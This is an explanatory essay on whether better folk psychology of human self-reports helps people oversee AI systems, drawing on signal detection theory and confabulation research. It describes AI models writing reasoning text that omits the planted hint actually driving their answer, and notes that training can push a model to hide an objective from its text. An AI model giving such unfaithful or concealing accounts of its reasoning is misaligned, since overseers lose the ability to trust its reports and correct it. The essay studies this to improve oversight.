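# Does Better Folk Psychology of Humans Improve How People Oversee AI Systems?

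## What the question asks and how an answer would be measured

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having people monitor an AI system and intervene when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) report in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now regard it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Much of the work is reading. Suppose an AI system recommends that a bank refuse a loan application, and explains that the applicant has missed two payments and has a high level of debt. The loan officer can accept the explanation and sign the refusal, or reject it and go through the file again. The explanation is clear and sensible, but it may be wrong, because the applicant's postcode could have tipped the recommendation towards refusal without being mentioned.

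The officer knows a similar problem from people, who also give clear and sensible reasons that turn out not to be the real ones. Psychologists have studied for decades how and when this happens. Would an officer who knew their findings judge the AI system's paragraph any better? That seems likely, but the idea combines several claims, and it is easy to mistake an officer who has become more suspicious for one who has become more discerning.

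### The terms

Folk psychology is the everyday beliefs people use to explain and predict minds, such as the belief that somebody who can give detailed reasons for choosing a flat must know why they chose it. "Better" folk psychology means beliefs that are closer to what research finds about humans. A self-report is a statement by a person or an AI system about its own reasons, states or reliability, such as "the missed payments decided it" or "I am 90% sure".

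Confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own reasons or memories. For example, a manager might favour a candidate because he shares her accent, then say in good faith that she chose him for his references. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with brain lesions who believe their false explanations and give them confidently. Because people who confabulate aren't lying, an overseer looking for deceit would be looking for the wrong thing. Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased towards a conclusion the reasoner wants or already holds, as when the same manager reads a friend's thin references generously and a stranger's harshly.

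The distinction that matters for explanations of what an AI system did is between plausible and faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A language model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 and 12 centimetres will typically write that the long side is 13, so the total is 30. If the question includes a false hint that the three sides add up to 32, the model may write the same steps but end on 32 and never mention the hint. A reader who does the sum will notice the mistake, but not where it came from. Researchers call such step-by-step text a chain of thought; "reasoning text" is a plainer name.

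Text can be faithful without recording every internal computation. Barez and colleagues ask that its steps make a difference to the answer, that the answer really depend on them, and that no critical cause be missing. They also want the reasoning to be sound, though less strictly, since a model can reason badly and report it truthfully. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that a self-report must be true for the right reason. For example, a system might have learned to describe itself as cautious and also happen to be cautious, with no link between the two. It would then still describe itself as cautious if it stopped being so.

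The loan officer therefore has to judge both whether the paragraph is faithful and whether the refusal is right, because a perfectly faithful paragraph can describe a bad decision. Many experiments on AI oversight measure only overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, so they bear only indirectly on the officer's problem.

### What has to be true

If better folk psychology is to improve oversight, four things must hold at once:

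1. People's beliefs about human self-reports are inaccurate, and teaching can correct them.
2. The correction makes people better at telling good reports from bad ones. It does not only make them accept fewer reports.
3. The improvement carries over to AI systems, whose self-reports must fail in similar enough ways.
4. It still works when the overseer is under pressure and has views of their own.

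Correcting people's beliefs about self-knowledge takes care, because people do sometimes know their own reasons. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) cites studies in which people accurately reported what had influenced their decisions, and others in which they did so less accurately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that people can also correctly describe what they considered and still be wrong about why they chose. A lesson that teaches students never to believe what people say about themselves replaces one false belief with another, and doesn't help them tell accurate reports from inaccurate ones.

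Gaube and colleagues identify three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues are available, the overseer notices them, and the overseer interprets them correctly. Knowledge of psychology could plausibly help an overseer notice and interpret cues, but it can't help them tell faithful paragraphs from unfaithful ones if the two look the same on the page.

The step from humans to AI is probably the most contestable. Barez and colleagues see a conceptual similarity between confabulation and unfaithful reasoning text, but warn readers against thinking of language models as human-like. They also list differences. People can often check a professional's account against documents and licences, but users of reasoning text often skip such checks. Training can push a model, by design or by accident, to keep an objective out of its text, whereas people do not normally undergo training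 that separates what they think from what they say. Researchers may also inspect a model's internals in ways that would be illegal and immoral with a human. The difference in training matters most for an overseer, because someone who has learned that confabulators are sincere might be too generous to a model whose training has rewarded concealment.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning text already invites readers to see a thinking mind behind it, and that seeing a mind makes it possible to hand over one's judgement. Teaching overseers to read AI text as they would read a confabulating human could reinforce that habit. But the paper also argues that people defer to what they consider superior, not to whatever seems human, and few would knowingly defer to a confabulator. It offers no experiment on this point, so such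 teaching could either increase or reduce deference.

According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer's prior beliefs, biases and sense of how serious a mistake would be shape how they interpret a cue. Workplace productivity targets can also reward quick acceptance over careful reading. A loan officer with forty files to clear by Friday may understand motivated reasoning well and still approve the AI's recommendations without checking them properly.

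### Telling reports apart and trusting them less

Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying yes-or-no judgements, separates the ability to tell good from bad from the general readiness to say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. For self-reports it needs two numbers: H, the share of good reports that the overseer accepts, and F, the share of bad reports that the overseer accepts. From these come

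d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. So z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(90%) about 1.28. Discrimination, d′, is zero for an overseer who accepts good and bad reports at the same rate, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The threshold, c, is negative for a lenient overseer and positive for a strict one.

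Suppose that before training, an overseer accepts 90% of faithful reports and 70% of unfaithful ones, so d′ is 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 and c is −0.90. The overseer then learns in training how unreliable human self-reports can be, and accepts fewer reports of both kinds.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful reports accepted (H) | 90% | 60% |
| Unfaithful reports accepted (F) | 70% | 30% |
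| Discrimination (d′) | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.90 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy if half the reports are faithful | 60% | 65% |
| Accuracy if nine in ten are faithful | 84% | 61% |

On a test with equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful reports, the overseer's accuracy would rise by five points after training. At work, where perhaps nine reports in ten are faithful, the same overseer's accuracy would fall from 84% to 61%. The overseer's ability to tell faithful reports from unfaithful ones has hardly changed. With these figures, the training raises accuracy only where fewer than about 57% of reports are faithful.

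Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake alike, and a bank or a hospital may not want to. If accepting an unfaithful report does more than about seven times the harm of rejecting a faithful one, the trained overseer comes out ahead even where nine in ten are faithful. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for people who check AI-assisted work. Turned round to fit an overseer who decides whether to accept a report, it puts the best cut-off at

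β* = (share unfaithful ÷ share faithful) × (value of rejecting a bad report + cost of accepting one) ÷ (value of accepting a good report + cost of rejecting one)

The overseer should accept a report when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a faithful report as from an unfaithful one. When faithful and unfaithful reports are equally common and the two kinds of error matter equally, β* is 1, which corresponds to a c of 0. If a plain instruction to be stricter moved the untrained overseer to that threshold, accuracy would reach about 65%, as high as after the training. A stricter threshold can therefore be worth having, but a manager can get one by instructing overseers, without training them.

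Some measures cannot separate the two effects. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calculates "false trust", the share of accepted AI answers that are wrong. For the invented overseer, with an even mix of faithful and unfaithful reports, false trust falls from 44% to 33%, and nearly all of that drop comes from the change in threshold. Small samples cause a different problem because they can produce rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. The correction in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* adds a half to each count, so someone who accepts none of ten unfaithful reports gets an F of 0.5 ÷ 11, about 5%.

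People can shift their thresholds without getting better at the task. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to decide whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from AI output that was right 70% of the time, presented in one of four designs. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed reliably between the groups. But all three designs that included a recommendation lowered c by 0.19 to 0.34, so people needed less evidence to say yes. The fourth design, which let people explore the evidence without a recommendation, had no clear effect on c. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge didn't affect their threshold. This word task is very different from reviewing a loan file, but it shows that measuring only accuracy can miss a change in threshold.

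There are signs that discrimination is also what people most need help with. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment on decisions made with AI advice. Relying on the AI too much or too little overall accounted for a modest part of people's shortfall against an ideal decision-maker. Most of the shortfall came from failing to tell the AI's good advice from its bad. Warnings and explanations do not obviously fix this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not weaken the influence of its false statements on their reasoning. Lack and colleagues write that, in medicine, almost all types of AI explanation change how much weight clinicians give to the advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect.

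An overseer who dismisses all of a model's self-reports also loses useful information. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), language models' explanations of their own answers helped people predict how the models would answer altered versions of the question.

### Whether anyone has tested it directly

A search of the literature up to early December 2026 found no experiment that teaches people about human confabulation, or measures what they know about it, and then tests how well they judge the self-reports of AI systems.

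A few works come close to this question. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in AI reasoning about moral scenarios and showed it to 800 people, who often trusted the reasoning when they agreed with its outcome, regardless of its flaws. That experiment varied the errors and tone of the text, and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* varied the type of explanation, but neither varied what readers knew about minds. *DeBiasMe* (2025) is closest in spirit, because it argues that lessons in using AI should make people aware of human bias. However, it is a position paper about a project still in progress, and it focuses more on users' own biases than on whether anyone's self-reports can be trusted.

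Researchers could test this directly by teaching one group about confabulation, giving a second group a general warning that AI systems make mistakes, and giving a third group neither. All three groups would then sort faithful from unfaithful AI self-reports, and the researchers would compare both how well they told the two apart (d′) and how far they leaned toward one answer (c). Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether learning about confabulation had helped or whether any warning would have had the same effect.

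Scoring overseers' judgments requires knowing which reports are faithful, and this is hard to establish. To identify unfaithful reports, researchers can plant a hint in the question, check that it changes the model's answer, and see whether the report mentions it. But Barez and colleagues caution that a report that mentions the hint may still leave out some other cause. Some reports labeled "faithful" would therefore be unfaithful, and an overseer who correctly rejected one would be marked wrong.

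## How accurately people explain their own choices

Psychologists who check human self-reports face the same scoring problem as researchers who check AI self-reports. Their usual solution, which resembles the planted hint, is to change one feature of the situation and see whether the people it influenced mention it. Early experiments of this kind suggested that people are bad at explaining their own choices. That view became very influential, but later work contradicts part of it.

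### Shared theories in place of observation

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the main source of the pessimistic view. It combines a review of earlier research with a series of small new experiments. In the best known, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. In a larger study, 378 participants chose among four different nightgowns and also tended to favor those further to the right.

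People made the opposite mistake too. In another of the experiments, students watched a short documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, yet 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly cause such a decision, using theories shared across their culture, rather than looking back at how they decided. Someone who enjoyed a party, for example, says it was because they liked the people there. On this account, they reached that answer by asking themselves why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checking that their worst enemies were not there. The answer may well be right, but if so, it is because the shared theory fits their case, and a stranger using the same theory could have guessed it too.

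If so, strangers should produce the same explanations. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, had women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would meet the reader later. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect such ratings. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

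| Quality judged | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers knew what had shaped their rating of the applicant's intelligence, where everyone agrees that academic results should count, but not what had shaped their other three ratings. For all four ratings, the outsiders gave much the same answers as the readers.

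If this is right, a sensible explanation is weak evidence about what happened in a particular case. The listener finds it sensible because they hold the same theories that produced it. A loan officer who hears a colleague attribute a refusal to missed payments will find the explanation plausible whether or not missed payments were the reason.

The applicant study is weaker evidence than those correlations suggest. Each correlation compares group averages across only five details, so it would not reveal a reader who knew her own mind perfectly. In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected to the statistical tests, reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about what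 would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledge that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that the experiments do not prove people could never be accurate.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking experiment also cannot show that any particular shopper was wrong. Somebody who took the right-hand pair might have taken it wherever it lay. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a method that could identify individual errors. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

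Participants noticed the swap immediately on 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. Unlimited time to choose helped a little, but even when the faces also looked very different, participants caught no more than 27% of swaps immediately. The researchers call this choice blindness.

Some explanations were plainly confabulated. One participant who had pointed to a blonde woman said they chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations still reflected the original choice and didn't fit the swapped picture. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said they had picked her because she smiled.

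The researchers then compared explanations of swapped faces with explanations of faces people had really chosen. Three raters, who did not know which was which, scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference. The lengths were similar too. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those explanations. Looking for vagueness or hesitancy would rarely have helped an overseer spot the confabulated explanations.

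The result does not require the more radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, in which confabulation may be the norm even for ordinary explanations. Confabulated explanations can resemble accurate ones without being common. Someone the participants had no reason to distrust had also given them false information about which face they had picked. Later studies found that people catch more swaps when the experimenter seems incompetent, and that choice blindness is rare for familiar choices such as known brands and political preferences.

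Those later studies appear in *People confabulate with high confidence* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021), which investigated when people give in to false information and when they resist it. Thirty people watched a see-through face and spiral, one on top of the other, and freely chose which to concentrate on. A program used scalp recordings of their brain activity to work out which image they were attending to. The screen then displayed one of the images as feedback. On three quarters of trials it was the one the program had detected, and on the rest it was the other. Participants, who knew the feedback could be false, reported which image they had concentrated on and how confident they were.

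Their reports matched the program's reading 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. Confident reports were right more often than unconfident ones after true feedback (80% against 58%), but less often after false feedback (46% against 66%). The confident mistakes occurred mainly when the brain signal behind the choice had been weak and variable. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine inner evidence with outside cues, and that when the inner evidence is poor, they base both their answer and their confidence on the cue.

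The confidence result has a problem, because the program read people's attention correctly on only about 78% of training trials. When it misread someone and then showed the opposite image as "false" feedback, the feedback was true, but a participant who confidently agreed with it was counted as confabulating. At that error rate, such cases could make up as much as half of the apparent confabulations. The researchers checked, on practice trials, that the signal was no weaker when the program misread it. Sixteen participants also did some trials without feedback, and their reports matched the program's reading more often then than after false feedback. False feedback therefore clearly swayed people, but how confident they were when it did is less certain. The experiment also asked people what they had attended to rather than why, which is a simpler question than the ones overseers ask.

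### What the critics dispute

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that psychologists have accepted unconscious influences too readily because their tests of awareness were inadequate. A good test should meet four criteria:

- **Reliability:** things that have no effect on the choice, such as a wish to look sensible, should not affect the answer.
- **Relevance:** the question should be about whatever actually drove the choice.
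- **Immediacy:** the question should come during the choice or as soon as possible afterwards.
- **Sensitivity:** people should have the same cues in front of them when they explain as when they chose.

Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking experiment fails on relevance. Shoppers usually looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose a shopper's rule was to prefer the current pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. With four identical pairs, she would choose the one on the right. She would have been comparing quality, so "quality" would be a true answer, and position would have mattered only because it set the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare this to a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a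 philosophical article, makes the related argument that sceptics treat the causes of a decision as if they were the process of deciding, and then blame introspection for missing them.

This is a fair defence of the shopper, but it is less help to anyone who relies on the shopper's explanation. A shop manager can't learn why the right-hand stockings sell best from the answer "they were better quality", even if it honestly and accurately describes how the customer chose. Overseers are often in the manager's position, because they want to know whether the decision would have been different if some detail had been different.

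The critics' other point is a stronger objection to Nisbett and Wilson. Newell and Shanks cite three studies from the 1980s in which people predicted or explained their own responses better than observers did. If that is generally true, people have some information about their choices that observers lack.

For a long time the argument made no progress. In a 1988 review of its first ten years, Peter White complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never made clear what they meant by a mental "process", and that it was hard to design an unambiguous test of whether people could observe one. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed data from White's own experiments and found no evidence that people report more accurately when they remember more of what happened. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson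 and colleagues (2006) called Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but could find no research programme that continued its work.

Wilson himself had by then conceded that the 1977 claims went too far. Wilson and Dunn (2004) argue in *Self-Knowledge* that much of the mind, including much of perception, motor learning and attitudes, is closed to introspection simply because of how it is built. In one of their examples, people tend to overestimate how steep a hill is, and joggers overestimate more after a long run. Yet the same tired joggers can tilt a board to match the slope accurately. Whatever guides their hands is not available to them when they give a verbal estimate. This is a strong claim about perception, but it leaves open how well people know why they rented one flat and not another.

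### Choosers who knew how they had chosen

By 1977, studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers had already found an exception to people's poor accuracy in explaining their own choices. Researchers asked these professionals how much weight they gave to different pieces of information, then compared the answers with the weights implied by their actual judgements. Nearly every study found some match, though it was far from perfect. Nisbett and Wilson thought the professionals were just reciting rules from their training.

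*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test with people who had no such training. The researchers recruited Americans online, in samples representative of the country for age, race and gender, and analysed results from 1,144 of them. Of these, 723 made choices and 421 tried to explain somebody else's choices.

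Each chooser made 100 choices between two options, with nine features of each set out in a table. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, which differed in features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they were real films, and choosers had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Choosers were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Afterwards, they rated how much each feature had mattered to them. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts: going by a single feature, treating every feature they cared about as equally important, or noting which option was better on each feature but not by how much.

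The researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's 100 choices to find out how they had really chosen. If someone nearly always took the larger home, whatever the kitchen was like, size would have a high weight in the model. The accuracy score was the correlation across the nine features between the weights a person reported and the weights that best fitted their choices.

The average score was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% identified the whole combination correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

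Each observer saw every choice that one chooser had made and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights and shortcuts accurately. This was a harder test for the choosers than the one in 1977, when outsiders had only a summary. The choosers were still more accurate, averaging 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for films, compared with about 0.63 and 0.32 for the observers. Choosers were also roughly a quarter to a third more likely to get the combination of shortcuts right.

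Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation, though they can't rule out others. A chooser might instead know from experience that they hate small homes, and infer the rest. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race and other traits. For somebody deciding whether to listen to an explanation, the mechanism matters less than the fact that the choosers knew something a well-informed and well-paid observer could not work out from their behaviour.

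The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the least accurate, at 0.32. The scientists' predictions about shortcuts, however, were almost exactly right. So decision scientists are too pessimistic about self-knowledge in at least one respect, and a training course written by them could easily pass on that pessimism.

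These results are partly compatible with the stocking study, because Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real causes are noticeable and plausible, and the size of a home in a table is both. Their theory fits less well with the choosers' advantage over observers, because they thought people's private knowledge would seldom help. Some of the earlier pessimism also came from method. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs all the features and adds them together, but only 40% of these choosers did, so someone who truthfully reported using a shortcut could have looked mistaken.

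The new studies did not test whether people notice hidden influences, though. Every feature was in plain view and was a respectable reason for choosing a home. Morris and colleagues suggest that a future experiment could add subtle visual cues and test whether people can report their effect. They also warn that people may not know, or may not want to admit, how social biases affect their choices. So the evidence for good self-knowledge is stronger for reasons like missed payments than for influences like a postcode.

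Accuracy also varied widely between people, from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the measured traits predicted a person's accuracy, including how much insight they thought they had into themselves.

### Reasons that suit the reasoner

The shoppers had no reason to want the right-hand stockings to be better. People explaining a decision at work often have something at stake, which adds a different source of error. In the standard account of motivated reasoning, published in 1990, the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished between wanting to reach an accurate conclusion and wanting to reach a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion still try to be reasonable. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they can find one.

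People are biased in how they search for evidence. They remember facts that support the conclusion they want, apply the standards that suit them and examine unwelcome evidence more closely. They feel objective because they do not notice this selectivity. In an experiment that Kunda published in 1987, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, to whom the warning did not apply.

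The need for a justification also limits motivated reasoning. A manager who wants to hire a friend can talk up thin references, because references are open to interpretation. If the job requires a driving licence and the friend doesn't have one, the manager has much less room to justify the hire. Motivated reasoning should therefore distort most where the evidence is ambiguous. The resulting explanation can also be hard to fault, since every fact in it may be true even though it leaves out others that matter, such as a rival candidate's stronger record. Overseers reason this way too, including about the AI systems they check.

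Most failures of self-knowledge should not be attributed to motive. Wilson and Dunn think the inaccessibility of much of the mind is a more pervasive reason for them, though they say motive is the one most commonly cited. They also report that no single study has met all the criteria for showing that people unconsciously repress unwelcome thoughts. A lesson that presented confabulation as a kind of self-deception would leave out cases like the stockings, where people were wrong about something they did not care about.

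### When a person's account deserves belief

The research suggests that how far to trust a person's self-report depends on the kind of cause and the circumstances. The table lists the main conditions. Those about timing and unspoken signals are less certain than the rest because Nisbett and Wilson proposed them without testing them separately.

| | More reliable | Less reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The real cause | An obvious and relevant feature, such as the size of a home | Something that seems too trivial or improper to matter, such as position on a table |
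| Standards | A profession teaches clear rules and corrects people who break them | Nobody has settled what ought to count |
| Strength of the choice | The person had a clear or familiar preference | The person barely had a preference, and somebody suggests an answer |
| The person's stake | They don't mind which conclusion is right | They want one conclusion, and the evidence is ambiguous |
| Timing | They explain soon afterwards | Much later, when stock explanations replace faded memories |
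| Type of evidence | Words and events | Tone of voice, posture, or things that failed to happen |

The table leaves out detail and confidence, tempting cues that did not distinguish real explanations from confabulated ones in the choice-blindness experiment. It also leaves out people's belief in their own insight, since those who thought they had good insight into their choices were no better at describing them. It is more useful to ask whether an outsider, given a brief outline of the case, would have offered the same explanation. If so, the explanation may still be true, but it adds little to what the listener could have guessed. Learning more then requires varying the suspected cause to see whether the decision changes, for instance by asking the manager to assess the same references under a stranger's name.

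## Students taught that bias works outside awareness

A manager who thinks she would notice herself favouring a friend has little reason to check her judgement by reading his references with a stranger's name on them. Whether people make such checks depends partly on what they believe about their own minds. In 2007 two psychologists tried to change those beliefs with a short article. Their experiment comes closer than any other on the subject to teaching people better folk psychology and measuring the result.

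### Inner evidence for oneself, behaviour for others

The lesson was meant to correct the belief that a biased person can find the bias by looking inward. Most biases leave no trace in awareness, so people who search their own thoughts tend to find good intentions and conclude that they are being fair. In *The Introspection Illusion*, Pronin (2009) gives that name to the habit of relying too heavily on inner evidence about oneself. People judge others mainly by their behaviour but pay little attention to their own.

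One consequence is the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), survey respondents rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. The travellers showed no blind spot for biases that people can notice as they happen, such as comparing themselves with somebody worse off during hard times.

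In another experiment, students at a selective American university read about a plan to mark down applicants from the Northeast. Students from that region found the plan irritating and took their irritation as a sign that they might be biased. But when the experimenter remarked that the questionnaire's purple paper annoyed people, Northeastern students rated themselves as less biased, apparently because they noticed their irritation but attributed it to the paper.

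*Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (Pronin and Kugler, 2007) compared how people look for bias in themselves and in others. Volunteers took what they believed was a test of social intelligence, and the experimenters told all of them they had done badly. The test-takers then thought aloud about whether the test was valid, rated its validity and said how far their score might have biased that rating. Observers saw each test-taker's score and rating and judged how far the score might have biased the rating.

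Observers saw more bias in test-takers who were harsher about the test (a correlation of 0.48), but harsher test-takers saw hardly more bias in themselves (0.17). Half of the observers also heard a recording of the test-taker thinking aloud, yet they saw just as much bias as the other observers. Most new observers who were asked about the test-takers' accounts considered them genuine, so distrust does not seem to explain why the recordings made no difference.

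There were only 27 test-takers, too few to rule out that the true correlation for them was as high as the observers'. A similar experiment, in which people rated their own personalities, produced the same pattern, though (0.34 for observers and 0.09 for the people themselves). It is also unclear whether the observers had the better method, because the test only purported to measure social intelligence and anyone who called it invalid had some reason to.

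The recordings may be the most important detail for oversight. An overseer reading an AI system's assurance that the postcode played no part is in the same position as the observers, who gave such assurances little weight without any training. Teaching people about the introspection illusion would mainly correct their beliefs about themselves. That could still help an overseer who is too sure they read a file fairly, but this is different from helping them tell which of the system's reports are faithful.

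### The lesson

Pronin and Kugler told students that the study was about how people understand scientific information. One group read a short piece, supposedly from the journal *Science*, called "Unaware of Our Unawareness". It described classic experiments, including work by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people did not know what had influenced them, and explained why looking inward is a poor way to find such influences. A control group read an unrelated scientific article. Then, in what they thought was a separate experiment, all the students rated how prone they were to various biases compared with their classmates.

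The control group showed the usual blind spot, but the students who had read about unconscious influences did not, a statistically significant difference. Pronin's chapter describes the study twice without giving the number of students or the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how precise the result is.

Pronin thinks the lesson worked because it taught students that they would feel nothing even if they were biased, which ordinary warnings leave out. Psychologists had often told people about a bias in the hope that they would correct for it, with mixed results. In one case, people who had rated themselves as better than average still insisted that their ratings were objective after hearing how common such inflated ratings are. On Pronin's account, people who are warned about a bias accept that it exists, but they check whether they can feel it and find nothing.

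For example, a doctor may know that gifts from drug companies influence prescriptions, but look into her own motives, find only concern for her patients and keep accepting the gifts. If she understood that she wouldn't notice the influence, she would have a reason to refuse them, however sure she felt of her motives. Some institutions already apply this principle, as when teachers mark papers without seeing the names or orchestras hold auditions behind a curtain. According to the *Princeton Alumni Weekly*, Pronin considers limiting people's exposure to biasing information the most effective defence.

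### What the students' ratings measured

The experiment tested only whether students rated themselves differently, not whether they made fairer judgements afterwards. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) lists whether they did as a question for future research.

The improvement is limited even as a gain in self-knowledge. If all the students in a class rate themselves as no less biased than average, their ratings are right as a group. But students who really are less biased than the others now rate themselves less accurately, and the lesson gave nobody any information about which students those were. This resembles the overseer who learns to accept fewer reports of every kind. In both examples, people have changed their general level of belief, but there is no sign that they can better tell one case from another.

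The students may also have given the answers the article suggested. Presenting the ratings as a separate experiment made this less likely, but they had just read, apparently in a leading journal, that people fail to notice what influences them. Claiming to be less biased than their classmates would have meant disputing the article.

Some of the research they read about has also since been called into doubt. The article drew on studies of behavioural priming, the idea that incidental cues can change how people act without their noticing. In a famous 1996 experiment, students who unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with automatic timing, they found no such effect, and the slowing reappeared only when the experimenters expected it. Other research in the article has held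 up better, such as the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The students had no way of knowing which findings would hold up. A lesson based on weak evidence could have changed their ratings just as much as one based on strong evidence, so the change cannot show that their beliefs about the mind had become more accurate.

### Attempts to repeat and explain the result

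A search up to early December 2026 found no direct replication of the education study. The blind spot itself is much better established. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments, with 969 people in total, in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021). They again found that people rated themselves as less prone to bias than others, by about one standard deviation. People also rated themselves as having fewer shortcomings of other kinds, by about a third of a standard deviation, which the original experiments had not found. This difference is one reason that FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". The new result also suggests that ordinary self-flattery contributes to the blind spot, although the effect for biases was about three times as large as for other shortcomings.

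In the nearest follow-up to the education study, a doctoral dissertation titled *The Role of Information and Reflection in Reducing the Bias Blind Spot*, Felmban (2015) tested 193 students from Western and Middle Eastern cultures. Some read that most people think they are less biased than others, and some wrote about the consequences of thinking this way. Neither exercise significantly reduced the blind spot. However, it was smaller among students who did a set of reasoning problems before the exercises than among those who did the problems afterwards.

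This is compatible with Pronin's theory, because Felmban's text told students about the blind spot, which is closer to an ordinary warning than to a lesson on why introspection misses bias. The original effect could also be fragile. Deciding between these explanations would require an experiment that gave both texts to comparable groups.

It is also uncertain whether the introspection illusion is the main cause of the blind spot. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) found the blind spot for all 18 biases it examined, in two experiments with 1,057 people. In one of the experiments, 404 people also reported whether they had made each rating by trying to get inside the person's head or by considering how people in general behave. Pronin and Kugler had found that people said they relied more on looking inward when judging themselves and more on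 general behaviour when judging others. In the new experiment, people said they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. The difference between a person's strategies for judging themselves and others explained only about 1% of the variation in the size of the blind spot.

These strategy questions, including Pronin and Kugler's version, ask people to report how they reached a judgement. This is a weakness because the theory being tested is that people often cannot see what shaped their judgements. The weak correlation therefore counts against the theory, but less than it would if the measure did not depend on introspection.

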